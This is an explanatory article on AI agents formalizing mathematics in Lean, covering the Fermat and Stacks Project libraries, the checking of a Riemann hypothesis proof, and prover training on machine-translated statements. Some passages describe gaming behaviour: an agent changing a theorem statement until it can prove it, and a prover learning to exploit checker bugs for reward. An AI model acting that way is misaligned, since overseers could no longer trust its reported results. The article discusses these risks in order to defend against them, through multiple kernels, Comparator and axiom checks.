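theorem sqrt_irrational (n : ℕ) (h : ¬ IsSquare n) :
    Irrational (Real.sqrt n) := by sorry
```

This repair breaks the first agent's proof, which now also has to prove that 6 is not a perfect square. That is easy, but a false lemma near the bottom of a large plan can invalidate a lot of the work that depends on it.

Anthropic's agents divided the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem this way, using Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Peng also works at Anthropic. Each statement is a node in a shared graph. When an agent submits a proof, the platform compiles it against only the statements directly below the one being proved, so agents can prove a theorem before anyone has proved its lemmas. The platform also stores an English description of every statement, which lets agents search for existing results before writing new ones.

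Checking each proof separately can miss circular reasoning. If one agent proves A from B and another proves B from A, both proofs compile, although neither statement has been established. Anthropic's team therefore rebuilt all the theorems afterwards as a single Lean project, where such a circle would cause an error.

The first attempts, without Prove2Me, failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research lab, they also duplicated each other's work. The successful run used new software for managing the agents as well as Prove2Me, and the failed runs contributed about 7% of the final code, not counting boilerplate. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* may therefore overstate the platform's role when it concludes that Prove2Me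 was the only difference between failure and success.

### Sphere packing and Fermat's Last Theorem

*Prove2Me* (2026) reports that the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a community effort to formalize one of Peter Scholze's theorems by hand, took about eighteen months.

One of the first big successes of 2026 concerned sphere packing, the problem of how densely identical balls can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022 for her work on dimensions 8 and 24. Early in 2026 the company Math, Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had helped formalize both cases. Kit Yates explains in Live Science's *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious prizes* that mathematicians wrote the blueprint and made sure the right concepts were in place. Gauss then finished the dimension 8 case in days, when the mathematicians had expected the remaining work to take months.

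Min and colleagues class such projects as only "semi-theory-level". The blueprints are much more detailed than a textbook, and experts have to break the argument into small lemmas written in a style close to code. These projects also took most of their definitions from Mathlib.

Meta's agents worked from textbooks instead. According to SourcePulse's *atlas-lean*, they turned 26 books into 483,917 lines of Lean and formalized 71.3% of the target statements. About 7% of the 46,203 declarations still lacked proofs.

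The Fermat project was much larger. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes an eleven-day run, from 7 to 17 August 2026, and the company published the result in September. Dozens of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines, including some 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate. They proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them.

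People wrote the one-line Lean statement of the theorem but no other Lean and no mathematics. They occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a theorem by Barry Mazur soon. But the agents built on earlier human work, following a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's proof, relying on Mathlib, and adapting 106 files from two existing Lean projects, one of them Buzzard's.

Before an agent tried to prove a new statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. On the ninth day they found that one was false, corrected it, and finished the whole branch that depended on it within three hours. These checks were not always reliable. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma based on a general argument, and another then found a counterexample by working through a specific case.

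The agents sometimes far overestimated how long work would take. They expected one step to take weeks, but an agent finished it in just over two hours, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

Anthropic says the run used about six billion output tokens from an internal model. The Next Web calculates that these would cost $300,000 at $50 per million tokens, the public price of a comparable model. The actual cost could be quite different, because Anthropic doesn't pay its own list price and the calculation leaves out the text that the agents read. Buzzard received £1 million for a five-year project to formalize the same theorem, although his project follows a more modern proof and also contributes to Mathlib.

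With this proof, every theorem on Wiedijk's list of 100 has a formal version in some proof assistant, as Buzzard notes in *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena.

### Finite simple groups and the Stacks Project

On 27 October, Axiom Math released a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. On 4 November, it released a 16-million-line formalization of the Stacks Project. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* calls this the largest integrated, reusable library of formalized mathematics ever built.

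For the Stacks Project, people had already done much of the work of a blueprint. Johan de Jong started the text in 2005, and hundreds of mathematicians have contributed since. Every definition and result has a permanent four-character tag, and each proof cites the tags it depends on. Axiom's website for the library shows these citations next to the dependencies in the Lean code, so a reader can see where a formal proof may differ from the one in the text.

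The company gave its agents only part of a plan. Ashvin Swaminathan, who works on the project, told Mehta that the agents found tasks for themselves and worked out which they could do in parallel. At first, one of the company's Lean experts taught them what good code looks like. Carina Hong, the chief executive, believes they have since acquired this taste on their own.

Agents had formalized the lower layers of large parts of number theory and algebraic geometry, which had not been tried with any method as of April. It is harder to tell whether these formalizations are faithful.

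### Why definitions are harder to check than theorems

A reader who trusts the kernel can check the meaning of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, because the statement involves only powers of whole numbers. To prove it, Claude's agents defined modular curves, Hecke algebras and many other objects. Some of these definitions are narrower than the usual ones, and some could be wrong, but this can't weaken the final theorem. At worst, the kernel has accepted a valid proof that takes an unexpected route. The same reasoning applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although its statement takes more care to check.

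The classification of finite simple groups is less convenient, because its statement has to define every group and family on the list. In a reference work such as the Stacks Project, all the definitions matter because they are part of what people want to use. The original text has 1,717 definitions, according to the project's own statistics.

If an agent states a false theorem, other agents will fail to prove it, but if it writes the wrong definition, as in the Bessel example, they may prove many true theorems about the wrong thing. A mistake can also affect many later results. In the Stacks Project, 7,366 items, about a third of all tagged items, build directly or indirectly on a single item.

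Those theorems test the definition to some extent. If agents define a geometric object incorrectly, some of the textbook's theorems about it will probably be false, and the agents won't be able to prove them. A large library therefore tests its definitions much more thoroughly than the perfectoid spaces project could when its only example was the empty space. But in these projects agents write both the definitions and the theorem statements. An agent that can't prove a theorem might change the statement until it can, leaving the wrong definition in place.

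Sometimes there is no agreed definition to compare with. In *Formalization of QFT?*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit discusses a Lean formalization of the simplest quantum field theory. It follows a book by Glimm and Jaffe in defining such a theory as a probability measure that satisfies five axioms. The original work by Osterwalder and Schrader used a set of functions with similar but different axioms. Woit argues that most of the effort went into making the theory fit the measure-based definition, which doesn't cover the theories that physicists use for fundamental particles and forces. He doesn't doubt the proof, but he questions whether this was the right thing to formalize.

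Researchers have few ways to measure how well AI systems write definitions. In April, Min and colleagues knew of only one benchmark dedicated to this, with 56 definitions from Wikipedia and 30 from research papers. They knew of no benchmark for whole theories.

### Reviewed and unreviewed code in the Stacks library

Axiom has split its library according to whether a person has checked the code. On its website for the project, Axiom Math describes the two parts:

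| Part | Who has checked the meaning | Who has checked the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| `StacksCore` | A person, who compared the code with the original text and brought it up to Mathlib's standards | Lean |
| `StacksFrontier` | AI agents wrote the code, and no person has yet reviewed it to that standard | Lean |

The total of 16 million lines does not distinguish between the two, so it can't show how much of the library anyone has reviewed.

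Axiom invites volunteers to move code from `StacksFrontier` to `StacksCore`. A volunteer first claims an item, so that two people don't review the same one, then checks it against the text and improves the code. Four named maintainers review every proposed change to either part. The eventual aim is to move as much as is reasonable into Mathlib.

The original text has 14,809 definitions, lemmas, propositions and theorems. If a reviewer needed half an hour to compare each with its Lean version, the whole text would take about 7,400 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person. Some items would need no review because Mathlib already has them or they don't apply to Lean. But the half hour would cover only checking what each item means. The library has roughly 1,100 lines of code per item, and a reviewer would also have to tidy much of it to meet Mathlib's standards.

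The original text grew at a pace one person could follow. De Jong is its only editor and "reads every line that goes in", as a fellow mathematician told Columbia News.

### Whether formal mathematics is still scarce

Axiom presents its library as ending a shortage of formalized algebraic geometry. Swaminathan described the field as a "black hole" in formalized mathematics, which left researchers with little to build on when checking new work in Lean. Hong argues that agents produce slop without a well-built library, and that bad early engineering choices make a library very hard to extend. Her argument is also a reason to review `StacksFrontier` soon, since a poor definition there would be one of those early mistakes.

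Buzzard has been open to AI-written libraries since at least February 2026, when he started *sloplib*, a discussion among Lean users. He wrote there that most Mathlib maintainers seemed horrified by the idea of letting AI write Mathlib, and asked what exactly the problem was. He needed a lot of theory about elliptic curves for his own project, and thought AI tools could already produce it, though with proofs perhaps ten times longer than necessary.

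After the Fermat proof, he told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations were now robust enough to build on. The Next Web reports that in his view the proof adds nothing to mathematics, because number theorists were already confident that Wiles was right. He thinks it matters because agents may soon be able to formalize new research as people write it. But he points out that Mathlib, which he helps to maintain, doesn't accept reviews by AI, and that its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of it has been poor. About 3,000 proposed changes to Mathlib were open in September 2026, twice as many as in August 2025.

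Anthropic's own account gives reasons for this reluctance. About two weeks after the run, the company asked Claude what might keep its proof out of Mathlib. The answer included these problems:

- The files prove several famous theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Mathlib wants the general versions.
- About a fifth of all lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.
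- More than 900 files are longer than Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, and Anthropic published the code without comments.
- Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair.

Claude suggested that people could still use parts of the code as a reference when writing their own versions for Mathlib. This would save some work, but a person would still have to understand each part.

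Other projects try to use less human review. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman describes a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for a library called "merely true", which would accept correct code regardless of duplication, generality or documentation. Lean Pool has higher requirements, but uses automatic style checks and the judgement of language models instead of Mathlib's human reviewers. It already holds 406 projects with 14.9 million lines. In Tau Ceti, people direct and review the plans, while AI systems write and maintain all the code. Tau Ceti's approach seems the most promising use of scarce experts, if the plans are detailed enough to settle the important definitions. Leaving those definitions to language models would bring back the problems with LLM judges.

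Formal text is therefore no longer scarce, but the number of new theorems is more modest. The final Fermat proof has 29,511 main theorems, and the Stacks Project has 13,092 lemmas, propositions and theorems. The total of about 43,000 is a fifth of Mathlib's, in about fourteen times as many lines. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Mathlib's count includes many small facts. The Fermat files also contain about 533,000 helper lemmas, but roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word.

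People who can confirm what all this code means now have too little time to check it. Mathematicians who want to cite a theorem from `StacksFrontier` need that confirmation. A company that wants practice problems for a prover needs it less, and can ignore most of Mathlib's rules about style and generality. The company would also know that each theorem is provable, because agents have already proved it. It wouldn't know that about a newly translated statement.

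Anthropic and Axiom have both put their code on GitHub, but there seems to be no public evidence that anyone has trained a model on it.

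## Accepting a machine-checked proof

A mathematician who hears that Lean has checked a new theorem still has to find out exactly which theorem it was and how thorough the check was. Buzzard set out a procedure for this on 12 November 2026, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Nine days later, the Lean and Mathlib communities applied it to Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It consists of four questions:

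1. Is the formal statement a correct version of the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Reading the statement and compiling the file is usually enough to accept a short proof by a trusted colleague. The Lean Language Reference recommends more care with AI-written proofs, and groups unreviewed ones with code written to deceive. Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, so a file written to deceive could interfere with the check.

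### Compiling the code and comparing statements

Buzzard illustrates the question about the statement with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a, b and c can be any natural numbers and n can be any natural number from 3 up. The Lean definition compiles, but the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition is only two lines long, so anyone who knows Lean and some mathematics can spot the mistake.

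Compiling a large proof can require a powerful machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Fermat proof, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it couldn't delete his files, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A successful build also doesn't verify the main theorem if it skips the file containing it, so the guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* include a check for this.

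Even if the right file compiles, a theorem called `riemannHypothesis` might not state the Riemann hypothesis, because another file in a large project could have changed the meaning of a symbol. A program called Comparator guards against this. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies the solution file, the names of the theorems to compare, a list of permitted axioms, and a trusted "challenge" file that states the theorems with `sorry` in place of proofs.

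Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data, so none of the project's code runs when a checker reads it. Outside the sandbox, Comparator then confirms that the proved theorem matches the one in the challenge file and checks the proof with one or more kernels.

### Axioms and unfinished proofs

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add an axiom, even one that states the theorem they are supposed to prove, so a proof is valid only if the reader accepts every axiom it uses. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas.

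| Axiom in the list | What it means |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Standard: two claims that imply each other count as equal |
| `Quot.sound` | Standard: a proof may treat equivalent objects as one, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4 |
| `Classical.choice` | Standard: a proof may pick an element from any nonempty type |
| `sorryAx` | The theorem, or something it depends on, has no finished proof |
| An axiom for a "native" computation | The proof relies on a result from compiled code, which the kernel hasn't checked |
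| Anything else | Someone added an assumption |

The list matters because Lean's editor shows two blue check marks next to a theorem even if one of its lemmas contains `sorry`. In the earlier example about √2 + √3, the main theorem would have had its check marks even though the lemma it relied on was unproved and false.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that has to work correctly for a check to be reliable. According to the Lean Language Reference, the trusted base after a Comparator run still includes Lean's logic, Comparator, the sandbox, at least one of the checkers, and the person who wrote the challenge file.

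Checkers became a more pressing concern in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a bug outside the kernel that could make a false theorem look proved (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The list of axioms still revealed the problem, and Lean's developers finished fixing the bug within five days.

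One defence is to run several checkers written by different people in different languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

Two of the four also have proofs about their own behavior. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision, and proved that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. A false statement has no such model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one unless set theory is inconsistent. The proof covers mistakes in con-leche's design and code, but not in the compiler that turns the code into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler, and prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm.

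This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. The circularity would cause trouble only if the official kernel had accepted a faulty proof and con-leche also contained a real error.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's main theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib, and each part of it has a short English equivalent:

| In English | In Lean |
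|---|---|
| For every complex number s | `∀ (s : ℂ)` |
| at which the zeta function is zero, | `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` |
| if s is not one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on | `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` |
| and is not 1, | `(_ : s ≠ 1)` |
| then the real part of s is 1/2. | `s.re = 1 / 2` |

The negative even numbers are well-known zeros of the zeta function, so the statement would be false if it didn't exclude them. The function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Mathlib has to give it one, so the definition also excludes that point.

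*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean and Mathlib communities published the day after the announcement, answers yes to all four questions. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the definition. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export. Community members wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement.

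Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the details. The five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and the Mathlib files match the official ones byte for byte. The export takes up about 62 gigabytes. Together with the update in Maier (2026), *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, his records show these results by the morning of 22 November:

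| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Official kernel, one file at a time | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| lean4lean, one file at a time | Accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| nanoda, on the full export | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, on the full export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-ron, on the full export | Accepted |
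| Official kernel, on the full export | Still running |

The last row conflicts with the communities' statement, which already lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. The conflict probably matters little, since the same kernel had accepted every file separately and other kernels had accepted the whole export.

Claude helped both to find the proof and to check it. It wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This overlap is less of a concern because nanoda and lean4lean are separate projects, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

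There is also some evidence that Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is correct. Combined with an existing formalization, Alpöge's proof yields Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is about 0.577. A reader who distrusts Mathlib's definition can read this statement instead. Maier reports that the proof of the inequality passed a full Comparator run.

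### Correct but not yet understood

According to Maier, Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero". But even Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has published a draft explanation of the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

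The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the proof "formally verified" but expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it hadn't decided about the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. A training reward doesn't need this acceptance, because it depends only on whether the prover has proved the statement.

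### When the statement needs new definitions

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check for faithfulness. It is short, and people had reviewed it and the definitions it depends on before there was a proof to accept.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. Buzzard found that for around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no particular reason to think that the rest would fail his tests, but people hadn't run those tests systematically.

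In those cases, a careful reader can see the gap by comparing two statements. The gap is harder to see when the statement depends on long new definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems, depends on more than 10,000 lines that aren't in Mathlib. The relevant definitions for Axiom's classification of finite simple groups are about 5,600 lines long, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

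He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly, since the agents couldn't have proved a version that left a group off the list. But a definition that covered too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal that error.

A formal theorem can also be correct but weaker than the result announced. OpenAI said in October that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of a Clay problem. After the Lean code came out, Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes. Small projects make similar mistakes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes applying Buzzard's questions to the website's 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements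 on the site claimed more than the files proved.

### What a reward can check automatically

For training, the four questions divide like this:

| Question | How to answer it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | A person reads it, along with any new definitions | Once per statement |
| Does the code compile? | Lean compiles it in a sandbox | Every attempt |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Comparator or a similar tool compares it with the challenge file | Every attempt |
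| Is the proof valid? | A program checks the axioms and runs one or more kernels | Every attempt |

The automatic checks need to be strict, because if a prover found a bug in Lean by chance and earned reward from it even once, training could teach it to use the bug again. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. Running a second kernel should add little time, since con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

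A training program also has to allow for checks that end without a verdict. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time gave no verdict on Alpöge's proof because they didn't support one of its constructions. A reward that treated this as a rejection would penalize a correct proof.

Reviewing a statement takes people the same effort whether a prover attempts it once or a million times. On Lean's public leaderboard, lean-eval, people already review each new problem once, and Comparator then checks every submission. The organizers ask for problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, with perhaps a page of additional setup, so reviewers have few new definitions to check.

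## Turning translated statements into training reward

Provers are trained on pools of about a hundred thousand to tens of millions of statements, most of them machine translations. These pools are far too large for people to review every statement, as they can with the problems on a leaderboard. How much reward a pool supplies depends on the quality of the translations and on whether the statements suit the prover's current ability.

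### The training loop

Most of these provers learn through some version of this loop:

1. A translator turns English problems into formal statements.
2. Filters discard the statements that don't compile and some of those that do. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) lists quality scores from a model, checks for contradictory assumptions, and judgements of whether the whole statement is faithful.
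3. The prover tries to prove each remaining statement. In some systems it also tries to disprove it.
4. Lean checks the attempts, and the training program stores the proofs that pass.
5. The prover trains on the stored proofs and goes back to step 3.

Researchers call this expert iteration, where the "expert" is the model combined with a search. The search makes many attempts and keeps only those that Lean accepts, so it finds proofs that the model would rarely write in one try. Training on these proofs then makes the model more likely to write them. OpenAI's early prover learned this way from statements that people had collected by hand, and it reached 41.2% on miniF2F, compared with a previous best of 29.3%.

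In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a small open prover on 96,967 machine-translated statements from a public dataset. Another 5,529 statements in the dataset didn't work with their version of Lean, so even a finished translation needs maintenance.

During a search, the model proposes a tactic, and Lean runs it and returns what is left to prove. If the tactic splits the goal in two, as a proof by induction does, the prover can work on each part separately. A finished proof earns a reward of −d, where d is the number of steps along its longest branch, so the prover learns to produce short proofs. Before storing a proof, the program tries to remove unnecessary steps. In one run it shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

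The software connecting the prover to Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs, which would have earned the same reward as valid ones. Kripner and Straka describe a correction and also recheck every proof as standalone Lean code.

### Statements within the prover's range

A translated statement is most useful for training when the prover proves it on some attempts and fails on others. If the prover never succeeds, there is no proof to store, and if it always succeeds, the stored proof is one it would have written anyway. GRPO, described earlier, also needs attempts at the same statement to receive different rewards.

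Suppose that each attempt at a statement succeeds with probability p. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It keeps a problem only if between one and five of eight attempts succeed, which also removes most problems that the prover nearly always solves.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Chance of mixed results | Chance of one to five successes |
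|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% | 85% |
| 90% | 57% | 4% |
| 99% | 8% | under 0.01% |

A statement moves down this table as the prover improves. It starts out too hard, supplies reward for a while, and then becomes too easy. Making more attempts helps with hard statements but takes more computation. At p = 1%, a group of eight attempts contains a success 8% of the time, while a group of 100 does so 63% of the time.

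NanoProof uses a matchmaker, copied from AlphaProof, to decide which statements to try next. After a set number of attempts, it lowers the priority of statements that the prover has never proved and of those it has proved several times in a row. Easy statements can still be useful, because a prover that always succeeds can get a higher reward by finding a shorter proof. A one-tactic proof can't be shortened, so Kripner and Straka also lower the priority of any statement that has one.

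### AlphaProof

The best-known prover trained on machine-translated statements is AlphaProof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about one million informal problems into Lean. A second network searched for proofs or disproofs of the translated statements and learned from those it found. It used AlphaZero, the algorithm DeepMind had earlier applied to chess and Go. When Lean users asked whether the training problems were synthetic, Wieser (2024), one of the developers, explained in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* that the formal statements came from informal ones.

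Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the AlphaProof paper, reports 80 million translated statements. If both figures describe the same training data, the translator produced about 80 formal statements for each problem. Some would be different wordings of the same claim, and some would be mistranslations, which are in effect new problems.

Translating a problem many times also helps compensate for a weak translator. If each translation independently had a 30% chance of being faithful, ten translations would include at least one faithful version 97% of the time. Real translators often repeat their mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, and repeated translation alone wouldn't identify which version was faithful.

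At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal, but some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problems that it had generated itself.

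AlphaProof is good evidence that a prover can learn a great deal from machine-translated statements. It is weaker evidence about how much their number or quality mattered, because the search and the amount of computation also contributed. Kripner and Straka follow AlphaProof's search closely, but they used roughly a thousandth as many statements and, by their estimate, less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Their prover solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts per problem. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap in ability between them comes from the statements.

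### Later provers

*Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) reports that a shortage of formal problems was hindering the training of large provers such as DeepSeek-Prover and Kimina-Prover, and that about 40% of the statements from Kimina-Autoformalizer didn't compile. Prover scores still rose quickly. Leang and colleagues collected the figures in the table, except for Seed-Prover's miniF2F score, which Kripner and Straka report. PutnamBench is a set of 672 Putnam problems in Lean.

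| Prover | miniF2F test | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion parameters) | 82.4% | 47 |
| Kimina-Prover (70 billion) | 84.0% | 10, by a smaller version |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion) | 88.1% | 86, with error correction |
| Pythagoras-Prover (32 billion) | 89.8% | 93 |
| Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | 99.6% | 331 |

The first four miniF2F scores are based on 32 attempts per problem. The PutnamBench results are based on 184 to 2,048 attempts, and Seed-Prover's number of attempts is unclear, so the table gives only a rough ranking. The table is also out of date. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems that reported solving all 672 PutnamBench problems in August and September 2026. The leaderboard entry for one of them names a general model, DeepSeek V4.

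Leang and colleagues built Pythagoras-Prover's training data from public collections of mathematics problems in English. An existing model translated each problem into Lean, and another step translated the result back into English and discarded the Lean version if the meaning had changed. Goedel-Prover-V2 then tried twice to prove the statement, and the statement and proof entered the training set if Lean accepted either attempt. When a problem of ordinary difficulty failed, a language model wrote simpler versions aimed at the step that had caused the failure. These raised the success rate of translation by 30% in relative terms. The process produced about 800,000 checked examples.

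Leang and colleagues saved the original hard problems for reinforcement learning, where they used the one-to-five rule. That stage brought only modest gains, which they take as a sign that the earlier training data were already good. The gains could also have been modest because the remaining problems were badly matched to the prover's ability.

Few developers have tested whether more or better statements raise a prover's score. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) criticizes developers for commonly releasing neither their training data nor ablation studies, which remove one ingredient at a time to measure its effect. It suggests, for example, that Kimina-Prover improved partly because it could write longer proofs, not only because of better data. Kripner and Straka released everything but lacked the computing power for proper ablations.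 Some of the clearest evidence that translated statements help therefore still comes from a 2022 experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which training on rough translations raised a prover's score by about five points.

### Useful statements per thousand problems

One can estimate how much reward a collection of English problems will supply by multiplying three numbers:

useful statements = problems × acceptance rate × share in range

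The acceptance rate is the share of problems for which the translator produces a statement that compiles and appears faithful. The share in range is the share of those statements that the prover solves sometimes but not always. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the acceptance rate rose from 57.7% for an agent built on GPT-5.2 to about 83% for the newest general models. The 20% used for the share in range is only an illustration.

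| Acceptance rate | Share in range | Useful statements per 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 57.7% | 20% | 115 |
| 83% | 20% | 166 |
| 100% | 20% | 200 |
| 57.7% | 40% | 231 |
| 83% | 10% | 83 |

At 57.7% acceptance, 423 of the 1,000 problems fail in translation, and about as many, 462, are translated but are too easy or too hard for the prover. At 83%, only 170 fail in translation, but 664 are too easy or too hard. A perfect translator would then add just 34 useful statements, while choosing problems of more suitable difficulty could add several hundred.

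The share of problems in range depends on both the prover and the source of the problems. With 2,048 attempts per problem, Pythagoras-Prover solved 93% of the miniF2F test problems but only 14% of PutnamBench. Better machine translation would not have helped with the 579 Putnam problems the prover never solved, because people had already written those statements in Lean. For the systems that now reportedly solve all of PutnamBench, many of the same problems may be too easy to learn from.

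A developer with a very strong prover therefore needs harder problems, which can make translation the main limit again. Many research problems use definitions that Mathlib lacks, so their acceptance rate could be far below 83%. The two rates also affect each other. If a translator does worst on the problems that are hard enough for the prover, measuring the share in range on hand-written statements will overstate the supply.

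The supply of training reward doesn't grow in proportion to the number of translations either. Eighty versions of one problem give the prover more to practise on, but once it has proved one, most of the others may be easy.

### Why a mistranslated problem can still be useful

The calculation counts only faithful statements, which may be too strict. The blog post *alphaproof and the imo* acknowledges that DeepMind's translations for AlphaProof didn't always match the original problems, but argues that this was unimportant because "they just needed a lot of problems stated in Lean." The forum post *The Age of Proofs is over* also argues that translation doesn't have to be fully reliable for training.

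The argument holds for the reward itself. When the kernel accepts a proof, the prover has proved the statement it was given. If a translator turns "for every real number" into "for every rational number", the prover may still need the same inequality and the same algebra, and everything it learns from them is correct.

Even a false statement can be useful if the prover may disprove it. A prover that refutes the earlier theorem `eq_five` with the counterexample x = 0 has made a valid argument and learned something about subtraction in Lean. If it could not disprove the statement, it would keep trying to prove it until the program ended the attempt. DeepMind's loop rewarded both proofs and disproofs.

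If these exercises are as good as faithful ones, the acceptance rate in the calculation matters much less. Many of the 423 problems rejected at a 57.7% acceptance rate might still have a translation that compiles and that the prover could learn from.

A direct test would train two copies of the same prover on equal numbers of statements of similar difficulty. One copy would get only statements that experts had confirmed as faithful, and the other would get ordinary machine translations. None of the results above come from such a comparison. They show that provers improve despite many mistranslations, but the provers might have improved more with fewer of them.

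### Too many easy statements

Some mistranslations are poor exercises because they are too easy. A program can catch the simplest ones by giving low priority to statements with very short proofs or dropping those the prover nearly always solves. Others are harder to detect. Suppose a problem is about a real number x with x³ + x = 1, but the translator makes x an integer. No such integer exists, because x³ + x is even for every integer x, and the prover can prove whatever the problem asks just by showing this. A weak prover may find this argument only some of the time, so the statement looks moderately difficult.

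A proof that derives a contradiction from a statement's own assumptions is valid, but training on many such proofs would make the prover more likely to search for contradictions. That helps it prove mistranslated statements but wastes time on faithful ones.

Keeping only the statements with a proof can make the problem worse. Suppose 80 of 100 translations are faithful, and the prover has a 30% chance of proving each of them per attempt. The other 20 are oversimplified, and its chance of proving each of those is 90%. After two attempts at each statement, it would prove about 41 faithful statements and 20 oversimplified ones, so the oversimplified share rises from a fifth to about a third.

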